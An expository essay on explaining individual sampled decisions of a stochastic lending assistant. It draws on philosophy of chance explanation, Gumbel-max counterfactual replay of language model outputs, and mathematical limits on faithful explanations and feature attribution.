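In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. He distinguishes plain questions about why something happened from contrastive questions about why it happened rather than some alternative. The answer to a contrastive question has to cite a cause that wouldn't have been part of the alternative's history. For example, Lewis once visited Melbourne because Monash University invited him. The invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. His liking for cities with good friends and plenty of trains doesn't, because it would also have been among his reasons for visiting Oxford.

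In a true chance event, the history up to the moment of the outcome is exactly the history that would have led to the alternative. There is therefore no positive answer to why this outcome occurred rather than the alternative, and Lewis says this holds whatever the probabilities are. We can still explain why the outcome occurred, because even a chance event has causes.

If the draw is a matter of chance, the bank can therefore explain why the applicant got "decline", by describing what went into the 10%, but not why she got "decline" rather than "approve". Lewis still leaves room for a useful reply to the second question, because he counts negative information as explanatory. Someone who asks why a CIA man was present at a politician's sudden death learns from the answer "just coincidence" that there was no plot. The bank could likewise tell the applicant that nothing in her file separated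 this run from the runs that end in "approve".

Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, doubts that the distinction removes the difficulty. He argues that even a chance event with a substantial explanation still happens, in a sense, for no reason if its chance was already fixed at some earlier time. Just before the draw, the assistant's probability of "decline" is 10%. That figure already reflects everything the bank can say about income and payment record, and nothing that happens afterwards gives a reason for the result. An applicant could accept all of the bank's plain answer and still feel, correctly, that it did not fully explain the outcome.

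Some contrastive questions do have answers when chance is involved. Lipton considers paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of those. Suppose Smith gets paresis and Jones doesn't, and only Smith had untreated syphilis. That difference explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, even though Smith was unlikely to get it. This question is about two people with different histories, whereas Lewis's unanswerable question is about two possible outcomes of the same history. An applicant who asks why her neighbour did better may therefore get an answer if their files differ.

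A defender of contrastive explanation could go further and appeal to the odds. On the lower stated income, the assistant's probabilities are 30/30/40, so the odds of "decline" against "approve" are 4 to 3. On the higher income, they are 1 to 6. Anyone who thinks that a factor can explain a plain outcome by raising its probability has little reason to deny that the low income helps to explain "decline" rather than "approve". *"Because" without "Cause"* also proposes that statistical arguments of Hempel's kind can answer contrastive questions. This reasoning seems right about the odds, but 30% of runs on the low income end in "approve", and the low income is part of the history of those runs too. The low income explains why a decline was more likely than an approval, but doesn't answer Lewis's question about a single run.

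### Woodward's case against explaining single outcomes

Woodward (2025) argues in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* that a probability does not answer even the plain question of why an outcome occurred. On this account, an explanation shows what something depends on, so it must name conditions that would have changed the thing explained if they had been different.

Quantum theory passes this test for probabilities, because it shows how the chance of a particle getting through a barrier changes with the particle's energy and the barrier's height. It fails the test for a single decay. "If the probability had been lower, this atom would not have decayed" isn't true, because atoms with a lower probability of decaying sometimes decay. So the theory explains why the atom had that probability, but not why it decayed. Woodward says the same of frequencies. If the assistant declined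 our application in 97 runs out of 1,000, the 10% probability would not explain why the count was 97, because other counts were possible.

If the probability had been lower, the atom might not have decayed, but this "might" is too weak a dependence to count as explanation, because it holds between any chance event and any unrelated fact. Woodward gives the example of an atom that decays in Los Angeles on a day when the sun is shining in Shanghai. If the sun hadn't been shining, the atom might not have decayed either, yet the sunshine doesn't explain the decay.

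Woodward accepts that some single chance events have explanations. Suppose a patient with untreated syphilis had a 25% chance of paresis and got it. Salmon treats this as a case where relevant statistics explain an improbable event. Woodward agrees that the syphilis explains the paresis, but says the 25% adds nothing to the explanation. The syphilis explains the paresis because the patient would not have got it without syphilis, which would be true even if nobody knew the percentage. The syphilis doesn't explain why another untreated patient stayed free of paresis, although that outcome had a probability of 75%. If another possible cause of paresis had been present, the explanation would fail, because the patient might have got paresis anyway.

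The bank can use these cases as a practical test. Suppose a higher income would have cut the applicant's chance of a decline from 10% to 4%. The assistant might still have declined her at the higher income, so her income doesn't explain the result. Suppose instead that the assistant never declines anyone with a clean payment record, and she has missed a payment. Then the missed payment explains her decline, even though the assistant declines only one in ten people with her file.

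Such cases can exist in real systems because, although the softmax formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, a top-k or top-p limit can remove it from the draw. To check whether this has happened, the bank should look at the probabilities themselves rather than count answers, because if clean applications had a 3% chance of a decline, the bank would see no declines in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

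### The reply from scientific practice

Woodward's main opponents argue from the way scientists use evidence. Michael Strevens gives the example of a gas that spreads through a whole box when someone removes the partition confining it to one part. Statistical mechanics, which treats a gas as a vast number of moving molecules, implies that this is overwhelmingly probable. As Woodward reconstructs the argument, the spreading is evidence for the theory because the theory explains it. If the gas had stayed put, that would have counted against the theory. Strevens concludes that theories do explain single events, and explain probable ones better than improbable ones.

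Hayley Clatterbuck agrees that theories explain single events but rejects the preference for high probabilities. Two brown-eyed parents who each carry the gene for blue eyes have, in the simple textbook model, a 25% chance of a blue-eyed child. Geneticists accept this figure because it is correct, although it makes each blue-eyed child improbable. She infers that accurate low probabilities explain just as well as high ones. On her account, a "decline" that had a 10% chance can be explained as well as an "approve" that had a 60% chance, whereas Strevens would say that the "decline" can be explained, but less well.

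Woodward replies that scientists can test a probability without deciding whether it explains anything. They count how often gases spread, or how many children have blue eyes, and compare the counts with the theory. This seems correct. The bank could check the 10% figure by running the application through the system a thousand times, and it would get the same result whichever view of explanation is right.

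He accepts, though, that the very high probability of an ice cube melting in warm water doesn't explain why this one melted. Many people will find that hard to believe, and their doubt suggests a better reply than the argument from evidence. If changing one feature of an application would cut the chance of a decline from 99.9% to 0.1%, almost everyone would say that the feature explains the decline. A test that rejects this explanation because one run in a thousand would turn out differently looks too strict. The reply is strong when the probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, but it weakens quickly in between. It doesn't apply to our applicant, whose decline was improbable given the facts the bank would cite.

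Hicks and Wilson take a middle position, holding that chances don't explain particular events but do explain why those events have the explanations they do. A bank that took this view would use the percentages to justify naming a cause, but would not give a percentage as the cause.

### Whether the seed supplies the answer

So far, we have treated the assistant's draw like the decay of an atom. An engineer will object that the two differ, because the seed fixes every random number in advance. If the generator produced 0.93, "decline" was the only possible result, barring rounding effects.

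Railton's account offers no way around this objection, because he insists that what doesn't happen by chance can't be explained by chance. He accepts that his account excludes gambling devices and weather forecasts if they turn out to be deterministic, so it would also exclude a pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic by design. Others use "chance" more broadly. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, argues against reserving the word for probabilities that arise from indeterministic laws of nature. Woodward follows the custom of discussing coin tosses as if they were chancy, though he grants that they may not be.

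The quarrel over the word matters less than the fact that the seed makes the contrastive question answerable. Once the seed is included, the run that ended in "decline" and a run that ends in "approve" have different histories, because they used different numbers. The applicant got "decline" rather than "approve" because the generator produced 0.93 rather than a number below 0.6. This answer meets Lewis's condition for a contrastive answer and passes Woodward's test, since a number below 0.6 would have changed the result. Even Salmon's classes need redrawing, because the random number separates identical applications into those that get "approve" and those that don't. The engineer is right that the seed completes the causal account.

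Knowing that the random number was 0.93 still gives the applicant almost nothing to use, and her next application will get a different number. What 0.93 means also depends on the arbitrary order in which the software lists the answers. If a programmer had listed them in the opposite order, "decline" would cover 0 to 0.1, "refer" 0.1 to 0.4 and "approve" everything above. The assistant would have the same output distribution, but 0.93 would have produced "approve".

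As Lewis notes in his list of ways an explanation can disappoint, the information may be true and plentiful but not the sort the listener wants. But an auditor may find the seed valuable, because with it and a faithful copy of the system she can replay the decision and check that the bank didn't keep drawing until it got the answer it preferred. An engineer can hold 0.93 fixed, change the income and see whether this run would have ended differently. For the applicant, the useful part is that the number had nothing to do with her, and the bank can tell her that without printing the number.

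Miller found that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind, so the applicant probably wants to know why the result was "decline" rather than "approve". If the draw counts as chance, that question has no answer on Lewis's account, and on Woodward's the percentages don't even explain why the result was "decline". If the draw counts as deterministic, the question has an exact answer, but the applicant can't use it. The bank can explain why her chance of a decline was 10% rather than 40%, since a lower stated income would have raised it. That explanation is true, but it answers a different question, and unless the bank states in its letter which question it is answering, she will probably take the explanation as the reason for her "decline".

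## Explaining a sampled output by what would have happened otherwise

Suppose the assistant approved our applicant's loan, and the bank later finds that she had overstated her income. The assistant's probabilities were 60/30/10 with the figures she gave, and would have been 30/30/40 with the correct ones. The bank wants to know whether the assistant would still have approved her with the correct figures. The two sets of percentages aren't enough to tell, because the question is about one past run.

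### Drawing again and replaying the same draw

To find out what the original output would have been with the correct income, the bank has to change the income and reuse the random number from the original draw. If it runs the corrected application with a new random number and the result is "decline", it can't tell whether the income or the number made the difference.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the first procedure an intervention and the second a counterfactual. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) criticise language model researchers for often confusing the two. By Pearl's standard, the usual counterfactual explanation, such as that a lower income cuts the chance of approval from 60% to 30%, describes an intervention.

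Which one is useful depends on who is asking. An applicant who plans to apply again needs the 30/30/40 split, because her next application will get a new random number. Somebody judging a past decision needs the counterfactual. Courts ask for something similar in medical malpractice cases. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) notes that the patient in such a case must show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's lapse.

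Reusing the seed is not always enough to replay a text output. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. To find out how the reply would have continued after "purple", a user edits the first sentence and feeds it back to the model. With the old seed, the random number generator restarts from its first number, but the original second sentence used later ones. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at every token, so that each step of the replay uses the same randomness as the original.

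### The Gumbel-max method

A replay also depends on how the software turns random numbers into an answer. Both groups use a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. It gives every possible answer its own random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest value in a sample. The software adds this noise to the logarithm of the answer's probability and picks the answer with the largest total:

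answer = the k with the largest log p(k) + g(k), where g(k) = −log(−log u(k))

Here p(k) is the probability of answer k, and u(k) is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each answer. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the procedure chooses each answer k with probability p(k), so over many runs its results match those of any other correct sampler. The noise is the only random part of the procedure.

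The table follows one run in which u is 0.5 for "approve", 0.6 for "refer" and 0.7 for "decline".

| Answer | Noise | Log probability, stated income | Total | Log probability, correct income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.37 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −1.20 | −0.83 |
| Refer | 0.67 | −1.20 | −0.53 | −1.20 | −0.53 |
| Decline | 1.03 | −2.30 | −1.27 | −0.92 | 0.11 |

The largest total is for "approve" with the stated income and for "decline" with the correct one. If the bank had logged this noise, it could say that the assistant would have declined her.

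More often the bank knows only that the answer was "approve". Many combinations of noise would have produced that answer, so the bank has to infer the noise. The simplest way, which Oberst and Sontag describe, is to generate many sets of noise and discard those that don't make "approve" win at 60/30/10. The bank then recomputes the answer at 30/30/40 for each remaining set and counts the results. A faster method draws the winning total first, then draws the other totals from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value. Ravfogel and colleagues apply this method token by token to sentences that a model has already written.

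Unlike the original 60/30/10, the resulting percentages reflect the bank's ignorance of the noise that produced the approval. That noise had one particular set of values, so there is a single true answer to what the assistant would have said.

### One application, several samplers

For the lending assistant, the percentages can be worked out by hand. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, give a formula for the probability that the Gumbel-max method produces the same answer i from two inputs that share their noise:

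P(i both times) = 1 / (1 + Σ max[p(j)/p(i), q(j)/q(i)])

Here p gives the original probabilities and q the new ones, and the sum runs over every other answer j. For "approve", the ratio of "refer" to "approve" is 0.5 before the change and 1 after it, so the larger is 1. The ratio of "decline" to "approve" rises from 1/6 to 4/3, so the larger is 4/3. The formula gives 1/(1 + 1 + 4/3) = 0.3. Originally, 60% of runs end in "approve", so 0.3/0.6, or 50%, of those runs would still do so.

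Every run that originally ended in "decline" would still end in "decline", because its log probability rises while the others stay level or fall. So the 30% of runs that end in "refer" on the correct income must have originally ended in "refer" or "approve". The formula gives 1/(1 + 2 + 4/3) = 0.231 for runs that end in "refer" both times. The remaining 0.069 comes from "approve" runs, so 0.069/0.6 = 11.5% of those would have become "refer". That leaves 38.5% that would have become "decline".

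Suppose the assistant uses an interval sampler, which looks up a single random number as in the earlier examples. An approval on the stated income then means the number was below 0.6. On the correct income, "approve" covers 0 to 0.3, "refer" 0.3 to 0.6 and "decline" 0.6 to 1. Half of the numbers below 0.6 still give "approve", the other half give "refer", and none gives "decline".

Even this result depends on the order in which the software lists the answers. If "decline" comes before "refer", "decline" covers 0.3 to 0.7 with the correct income, and every lost approval becomes a "decline" instead.

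| What the bank does after observing "approve" | Approve | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws again | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Keeps the Gumbel noise | 50% | 11.5% | 38.5% |
| Keeps the number, order approve, refer, decline | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Keeps the number, order approve, decline, refer | 50% | 0% | 50% |

All of these samplers give 60/30/10 on the stated income and 30/30/40 on the correct one, so the bank could run each of them a million times on both applications and find no difference between the samplers. Oberst and Sontag stress that no amount of data on a system's behaviour can show which mechanism is at work. We therefore can't tell from observed behaviour what would have happened in a given run.

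A bank that runs the model itself can get round this by reading the sampling code and logging the random numbers. It can then state, as a fact about its own system, whether a different income would have changed the result, so its answer passes Woodward's test. But whether the overstated income saved this applicant from a "decline" could depend on a detail of the code that nobody thought about, such as the order of a list.

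A bank that buys the model from an outside company probably sees neither the code nor the numbers, so it has to make an assumption or give a range. If it assumes nothing beyond the two sets of probabilities, the chance that the approval would have become a "decline" is between 0 and 67%. The chance reaches 67% only with an odd but possible sampler, in which every "decline" on the correct income comes from a run that had ended in "approve".

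In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) calculate such ranges for a more serious case. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's routine scans, she dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. Haugh and Singal search over all the mechanisms that fit the known probabilities and report the lowest and highest answers. A wide range shows that any single figure would depend heavily on an assumption.

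### Whether stability justifies the Gumbel choice

Oberst and Sontag defend the Gumbel-max method with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the observed answer was i, the replay can give a different answer j only if the change increased the ratio of j's probability to i's.

Their example shows what can go wrong without the condition. Four results have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and a change turns these into 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The second result occurred. If an interval sampler lists the results in order, its random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that belongs to the third result after the change. The replay therefore always gives the third result, although its probability fell and the second result's probability stayed the same. The stability condition rules this out. The Gumbel-max method satisfies the condition, and in this example it would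 keep the second result 77% of the time and switch to the fourth otherwise.

Most people would find the Gumbel answer more natural, but the condition constrains the lending assistant's results much less. The change in income multiplies the probability of "approve" by 0.5, "refer" by 1 and "decline" by 4. Both alternatives became more likely relative to "approve", so the condition allows an approval to switch to either. It does forbid any run from switching to "approve", so every approval on the correct income must come from a run that was already an approval. Therefore 50% of the original approvals must remain approvals. The other half can become all "refer", all "decline" or any mixture, and every sampler in the table satisfies the condition. The 11.5% and 38.5% come from the Gumbel distribution, not the condition.

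When Oberst and Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max method, they didn't know whether any other general mechanism satisfied stability. Haugh and Singal found others that do, and showed that the condition can allow results it seems designed to prevent. In their example, an untreated patient has a 20% chance of a bad outcome, 30% of a better one and 50% of the best. Treatment changes this to 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. The stability condition still allows a patient who had the better outcome without treatment to have had the bad one with it, because treatment lowers the probability of the better outcome relative to that of the bad one. The Gumbel-max method gives this impossible result a probability of about 6%.

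The method also doesn't keep the original answer as often as it could. Across all runs of the lending assistant, whatever the first answer, it leaves the answer unchanged 63% of the time, compared with 70% for the interval sampler with "decline" listed second. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single mechanism keeps the original answer most often for every pair of inputs. They suggest choosing a mechanism to suit its purpose, such as the one that gives the least noisy estimate of a treatment's effect. That is sensible for a statistician who wants an average, but choosing a sampler because it reduces noise in an estimate doesn't show what happened in the bank's system.

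Ravfogel and colleagues offer another defence, based on a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In the model, a person gives each option a score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and chooses the option with the highest total. If a system works this way, has more than two options and produces softmax probabilities, the noise must be Gumbel. The mathematics is correct, but the argument applies only if the system works like Thurstone's model, and a programmer need not write a sampler that way. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that their choice is mainly an appeal to precedent.

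The Gumbel choice is easier to justify as engineering. If an operator builds the Gumbel-max method into the system before anyone asks about a decision, as Chatzi and colleagues did with their models, the replays are correct for that system whether or not stability is appealing. A top-k or top-p limit can break the stability condition. The replay is still correct, but it may switch answers without the kind of reason that stability requires.

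An untestable assumption also matters less when the counterfactuals only direct a person's attention. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and asked what would have happened under a treatment policy that a computer had learned. About 10% of the patients had died but were discharged from hospital in the replay. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these cases and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the learned model had no data on blood sugar. The predicted recoveries were wrong, but they led them to a fault that standard estimates of the policy's overall performance had missed.

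### Replaying the output of language models

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to two language models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They kept the prompt the same, changed the model, and asked what a given sentence would have been if the modified model had written it. In one case, they used MEMIT, a technique that alters some of the model's weights to replace a single fact, to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. In others, they pushed the model's internal signals towards honesty or a different gender, or compared the original LLaMA model with the version trained to follow instructions.

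If such changes affected only their target, replaying unrelated sentences with the same noise would leave them unchanged. To test this, the researchers gave each original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and ran the modified model with it. MEMIT changed the text least, but the replayed text still typically differed from the original by 10–15%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Other changes had larger effects. The original LLaMA model described an Egyptian named Ahmed Hosny as a weightlifter, while the instruction-trained version, run with the same noise, described him as a squash player.

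They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model put it in Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. That percentage probably understates how often the edited model would choose Rome in a new run, because the replay reuses the noise that produced "Paris" the first time, and that noise still favours "Paris". The edit also changed other facts. One sentence credited an invented Frenchman with founding the museum in Paris in 1308, and its replay credited Pope Hadrian with founding it in Rome in 1108.

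Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead, which is closer to the bank's problem. Using Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, they generated answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each answer and had the model rewrite everything after it. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original random noise than when they drew new noise. When they repeated the test on the Llama model with an interval sampler, reusing the noise again kept the text closer to the original, but not as close as with the Gumbel method. The choice of sampler therefore matters in real models as well as in invented examples.

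The researchers then used replays to look for bias. The Llama model invented census records for 114 people, in which men and women had the same median income. When they changed a person's sex and kept the noise the same, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The equal medians had hidden this effect. A bank could test its assistant in the same way, but it should report the average change rather than the number of people affected. The average depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every correct sampler, while the number of people whose result changes depends on which sampler is used.

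### When one word changes the rest

The lending assistant's answer is a single choice, but most language model outputs are long, and a replay of a long text can drift far from the original. In a story that Chatzi and colleagues generated, Captain Lyra searches for a golden island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the same noise, the next sentence was identical. Then the wording shifted slightly, and the story ended with Maeve in the arms of her lost love. Renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeats Lyra. Deleting the word "trusty" from the ship's description changed only the last few words of the story.

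A small shift in probability may leave the first fifty tokens unchanged but change the fifty-first, where two candidates were almost equally likely to be chosen. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the model then continues a different text. The stored noise also loses most of its meaning from that point, because the software stores it by position, and noise that helped choose a verb in the original output may now help choose a comma.

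This is a problem for the bank if the assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers. Correcting the income might change one early word, which might lead to a different line of argument that ends in "decline". If the noise and the sampler are known, it is still true that the assistant would have declined the application. But correcting a spelling mistake might have had the same effect, so the bank couldn't conclude that the assistant had given weight to the income. Researchers who sample the reasoning text many times avoid relying on a single replay. The bank could also replay the run with edits that ought not to matter, such as a new reference number. If those edits turn "approve" into "decline" about as often as the corrected income does, the replay is a poor reason to attribute the decision to the income.

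## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

A bank that can't explain a single draw can still try to explain the output distribution behind it. For one application, a line such as "60% approve, 30% refer, 10% decline" is enough. Explaining how the assistant arrives at such figures for every application it might receive is much harder. The code and weights describe this perfectly, but nobody can read billions of numbers, and the explanations people can read all leave something out. Suzuki and Wang argue in a preprint that better methods won't remove this problem. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful.

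### Performance, complexity and complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by the probability that the system gives to the correct output. The log-perplexity of output y for input x is −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives to y, so a good system has a low average log-perplexity on correct outputs. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a correct output has a log-perplexity of 0 bits if its probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 10 bits if it was 1 in 1,024.

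The environment's complexity is measured with Kolmogorov complexity, where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is low. A string with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself, because the program has to contain the string. An environment is complex if the correct outputs have high complexity on average, even given the inputs.

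The definition of faithfulness uses a fixed program, called the interpretation function, that turns written explanations into probabilities. An explanation is completely faithful if this program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired accuracy. Without this requirement, people could number all possible systems and offer "system 12" as a complete explanation of the twelfth.

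The definition concerns what a system does rather than why. "60% approve, 30% refer, 10% decline" is a completely faithful explanation of the assistant's behaviour on our application, even though it doesn't mention income. An engineer who also wants to explain the internal workings can count the model's internal signals as part of its output, and the theorem still applies.

### The inequality and why it holds

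For any system, input x and output y, and any completely faithful explanation e of the system's behaviour on x, Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits that one character takes (7 for plain English text). The constant c is the same for every system, input and output. Apart from c and the small logarithmic term, the log-perplexity and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the output. So if the correct outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

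The proof shows how to rebuild the output from the explanation. The possible outputs lie end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability, as in the interval sampler. A few binary digits can then pick out an interval inside any stretch. For our application, the code 0 picks out 0 to 0.5, which lies inside "approve". The code 110 picks out 0.75 to 0.875, inside "refer", and 1111 picks out 0.9375 to 1, inside "decline". Probable outputs get short codes, and in the version that Suzuki and Wang use, a code is never more than four digits longer than the log-perplexity of its output.

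The explanation and the code for y can be combined into one program that computes the probabilities from the explanation, lays out the line, finds the stretch that contains the coded interval and prints y. This program can't be shorter than the shortest program that prints y given x, whose length is C(y | x). The logarithmic term covers the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins, and c covers the fixed parts, including the interpretation function. This method of coding is standard and the argument looks sound, but it is less clear how much we can learn from it about real systems.

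### Coin tosses and a fixed string

Suppose a system outputs 1,000 fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s. Every sequence has probability 2^−1000, so the log-perplexity is always 1,000 bits. The complexity of a typical sequence is also about 1,000 bits, because fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, and they can print fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2^1000 possible sequences. Since the log-perplexity matches the complexity, the explanation can be very short. "1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin" is enough, because anyone can work out the probability of any sequence from it.

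Suppose instead that a system always outputs the same patternless string of 1,000 bits. Such strings must exist, since there are fewer programs shorter than 1,000 bits than strings of that length. The output never varies, so the system's log-perplexity is zero. But the explanation still has to be about 1,000 bits long, or roughly 140 characters of plain text if we ignore the constant, because in effect it has to contain the string.

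| System | Log-perplexity | Complexity of the output | Shortest faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fair coin tosses | 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | One line |
| One fixed patternless string | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits |
| First half fixed, second half tosses | 500 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 500 bits |

Chance is therefore easy to describe as a distribution. Explanations get long because of learned structure, the particular ways the output depends on the input that no short rule summarizes. In the lending assistant, the softmax formula and the temperature setting can be stated in a few lines, but everything the model learned about loan applications is in its weights.

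These calculations assume true randomness, as Suzuki and Wang do when they define Q. If a pseudo-random generator produces a million tosses, their complexity is far below a million bits, because a program can reproduce them from the seed and the generator's code. But the one-line description is still the best available to anyone without the seed.

The last row of the table also describes a tempting shortcut, in which somebody explains the fixed-string system by giving the first 500 bits and saying that the rest are coin tosses. This explanation is half as long, but it is faithful only to a worse system, whose log-perplexity on the real string is 500 bits. By the inequality, each bit cut from the explanation in this way loses about one bit of performance. A bank takes the same shortcut when it writes that "the assistant refers 30% of applications like yours". That may be true of the group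 even if the assistant always refers some of its members and never refers the others. The applicant would read the 30% as chance, although it reflects structure that the bank left out to save space.

Some kinds of complexity don't lengthen the explanation. Suzuki and Wang take a simple distribution over infinitely many outputs and move a tiny amount of probability to one output that has no short description. Any exact program for the new distribution must be long because it has to identify that output. But a system that ignores the change performs almost as well as possible, and its explanation is still short. Similarly, a lending market with many odd exceptions doesn't necessarily make the assistant hard to explain if those exceptions hardly ever affect a decision.

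### How far the theorem reaches

Nobody can put real numbers into the inequality, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string and Suzuki and Wang give no value for c. Finding a short program for a set of outputs proves that their complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is high. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that human language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, on the grounds that nobody could generate good text before large language models. That history is suggestive, but engineers were looking for systems they could train, which needn't be the shortest possible.

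A model with 7 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take about 14 years. The weights are therefore not a usable explanation, but their size doesn't rule out a much shorter one.

The limit for a single output is also weaker than it looks. A program can always print y by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much more than the length of y. When the only answers are "approve", "refer" and "decline", the complexity is a few bits plus a constant, and the inequality places no practical limit on the explanation for one application. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to the whole system by noting that a general explanation must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for any single input.

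The proof gives a stronger limit when applied to a whole batch of applications. Suppose underwriters have made 100,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the assistant gives each correct decision a probability of 95%. The total log-perplexity is about 7,400 bits. If the shortest program that reproduces the decisions from the files were 50,000 bits long, a figure invented for illustration, a faithful explanation would need roughly 42,600 bits, again ignoring the constant. That is about 6,000 characters, or around 1,000 words, which is too long for a letter but short enough for an auditor to read. The true program length can't be much above 100,000 bits, because a program could just list the decisions. At 100,000 bits, the explanation would need a little over 2,000 words. At 7,400 bits or less, the theorem would set no minimum length, and the bank can't use the theorem to find out which case applies.

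The constant is another weak point because it includes a term equal to minus three times the length of the interpretation function. If the explanations are in ordinary English, that function has to interpret English, and its program might be as large as a language model. The constant could then be minus several billion bits, and the inequality would rule out very little. Human readers also bring knowledge that shortens an explanation. An underwriter can learn a lot from the short explanation "It applies the usual affordability rules" because she already knows the rules.

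Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in for interpretability because they assume that nobody can understand an extremely long explanation. They answer the objection that a long but regular text may be easy to follow by noting that it would have a short equivalent. Length is a reasonable measure for something a person must take in as a whole, but less so for a work of reference. Accountants, for example, use the tax code by looking up the relevant part, without memorising the whole. A short explanation can also be useless. "The 1,000 binary digits of pi that follow the trillionth" specifies a string exactly, but the reader would need an enormous calculation to find the digits. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for computing time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation.

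The biggest restriction is that the explanation must be completely faithful. An explanation that gave every probability to within one percentage point would fail the definition, though few applicants would mind the error. Suzuki and Wang leave to future work how short an approximate explanation could be. They conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This is good advice, but it hardly depends on the theorem, since European and American law already requires less than a complete account.

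### Limits on feature attribution

Other researchers have proved limits on particular kinds of partial explanation that don't depend on Kolmogorov complexity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the system's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the system adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients scores a feature by adding up the output's sensitivity to it along a path from a comparison case to the case being explained.

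Suppose a system uses only one feature, income, and approves our applicant 60% of the time and comparison applicants 50% of the time on average. Completeness then requires income to have a score of 10 points, whether the approval rate rises or falls with income around her level. The rate can fall there if applicants who earn much more or much less are approved rarely enough to keep the average at 50%. An applicant who reads the positive score as advice to earn more would be right if the rate rises around her level, but wrong if it falls.

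Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any kind of behaviour a user might want to check near her own case. They treat the user's task as a test between two possibilities, such as "raising this feature helps" and "raising it hurts". They show that the shares of correct verdicts under the two possibilities, each taken in the worst case over the models that fit it, add up to at most 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves. The result covers both advice on how to get a better decision and checks on whether a system uses a feature it should ignore.

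The proof assumes that the possible models include some that can behave in any chosen way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. It also assumes that some of the comparison cases lie outside the range she is asking about. If the user knows that the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still work well on a given lending system, but its scores alone don't guarantee that. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, on average across a family of very simple one-feature formulas, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also report experiments on trained networks in which SHAP did little better than guessing.

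The theorem does not apply to some simpler methods. The gradient, the slope of the output at the applicant's exact position, always shows whether a small enough change would affect the output, but it may mislead about larger changes. For those, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary.

This is good advice for the bank, but following it takes more runs when the system is stochastic. The theorem treats the output as an exact number, but the bank has to estimate the approval rate from repeated runs. With 100 runs at each of two incomes, it would easily detect a fall from 60% to 30%. To measure a fall from 60% to 57% with a standard error of one percentage point, it would need nearly 5,000 runs at each income.

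*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that hide some features and watch how the output changes, as LIME and SHAP do. No such method can guarantee, for every system, an explanation that is simple, matches the system's output for the case at hand (efficiency), and stays the same whichever features are hidden (consistency). This is because an explanation that never changes and always matches the system's output behaves exactly like the system, so if the system is too complicated to count as simple, the explanation is too.

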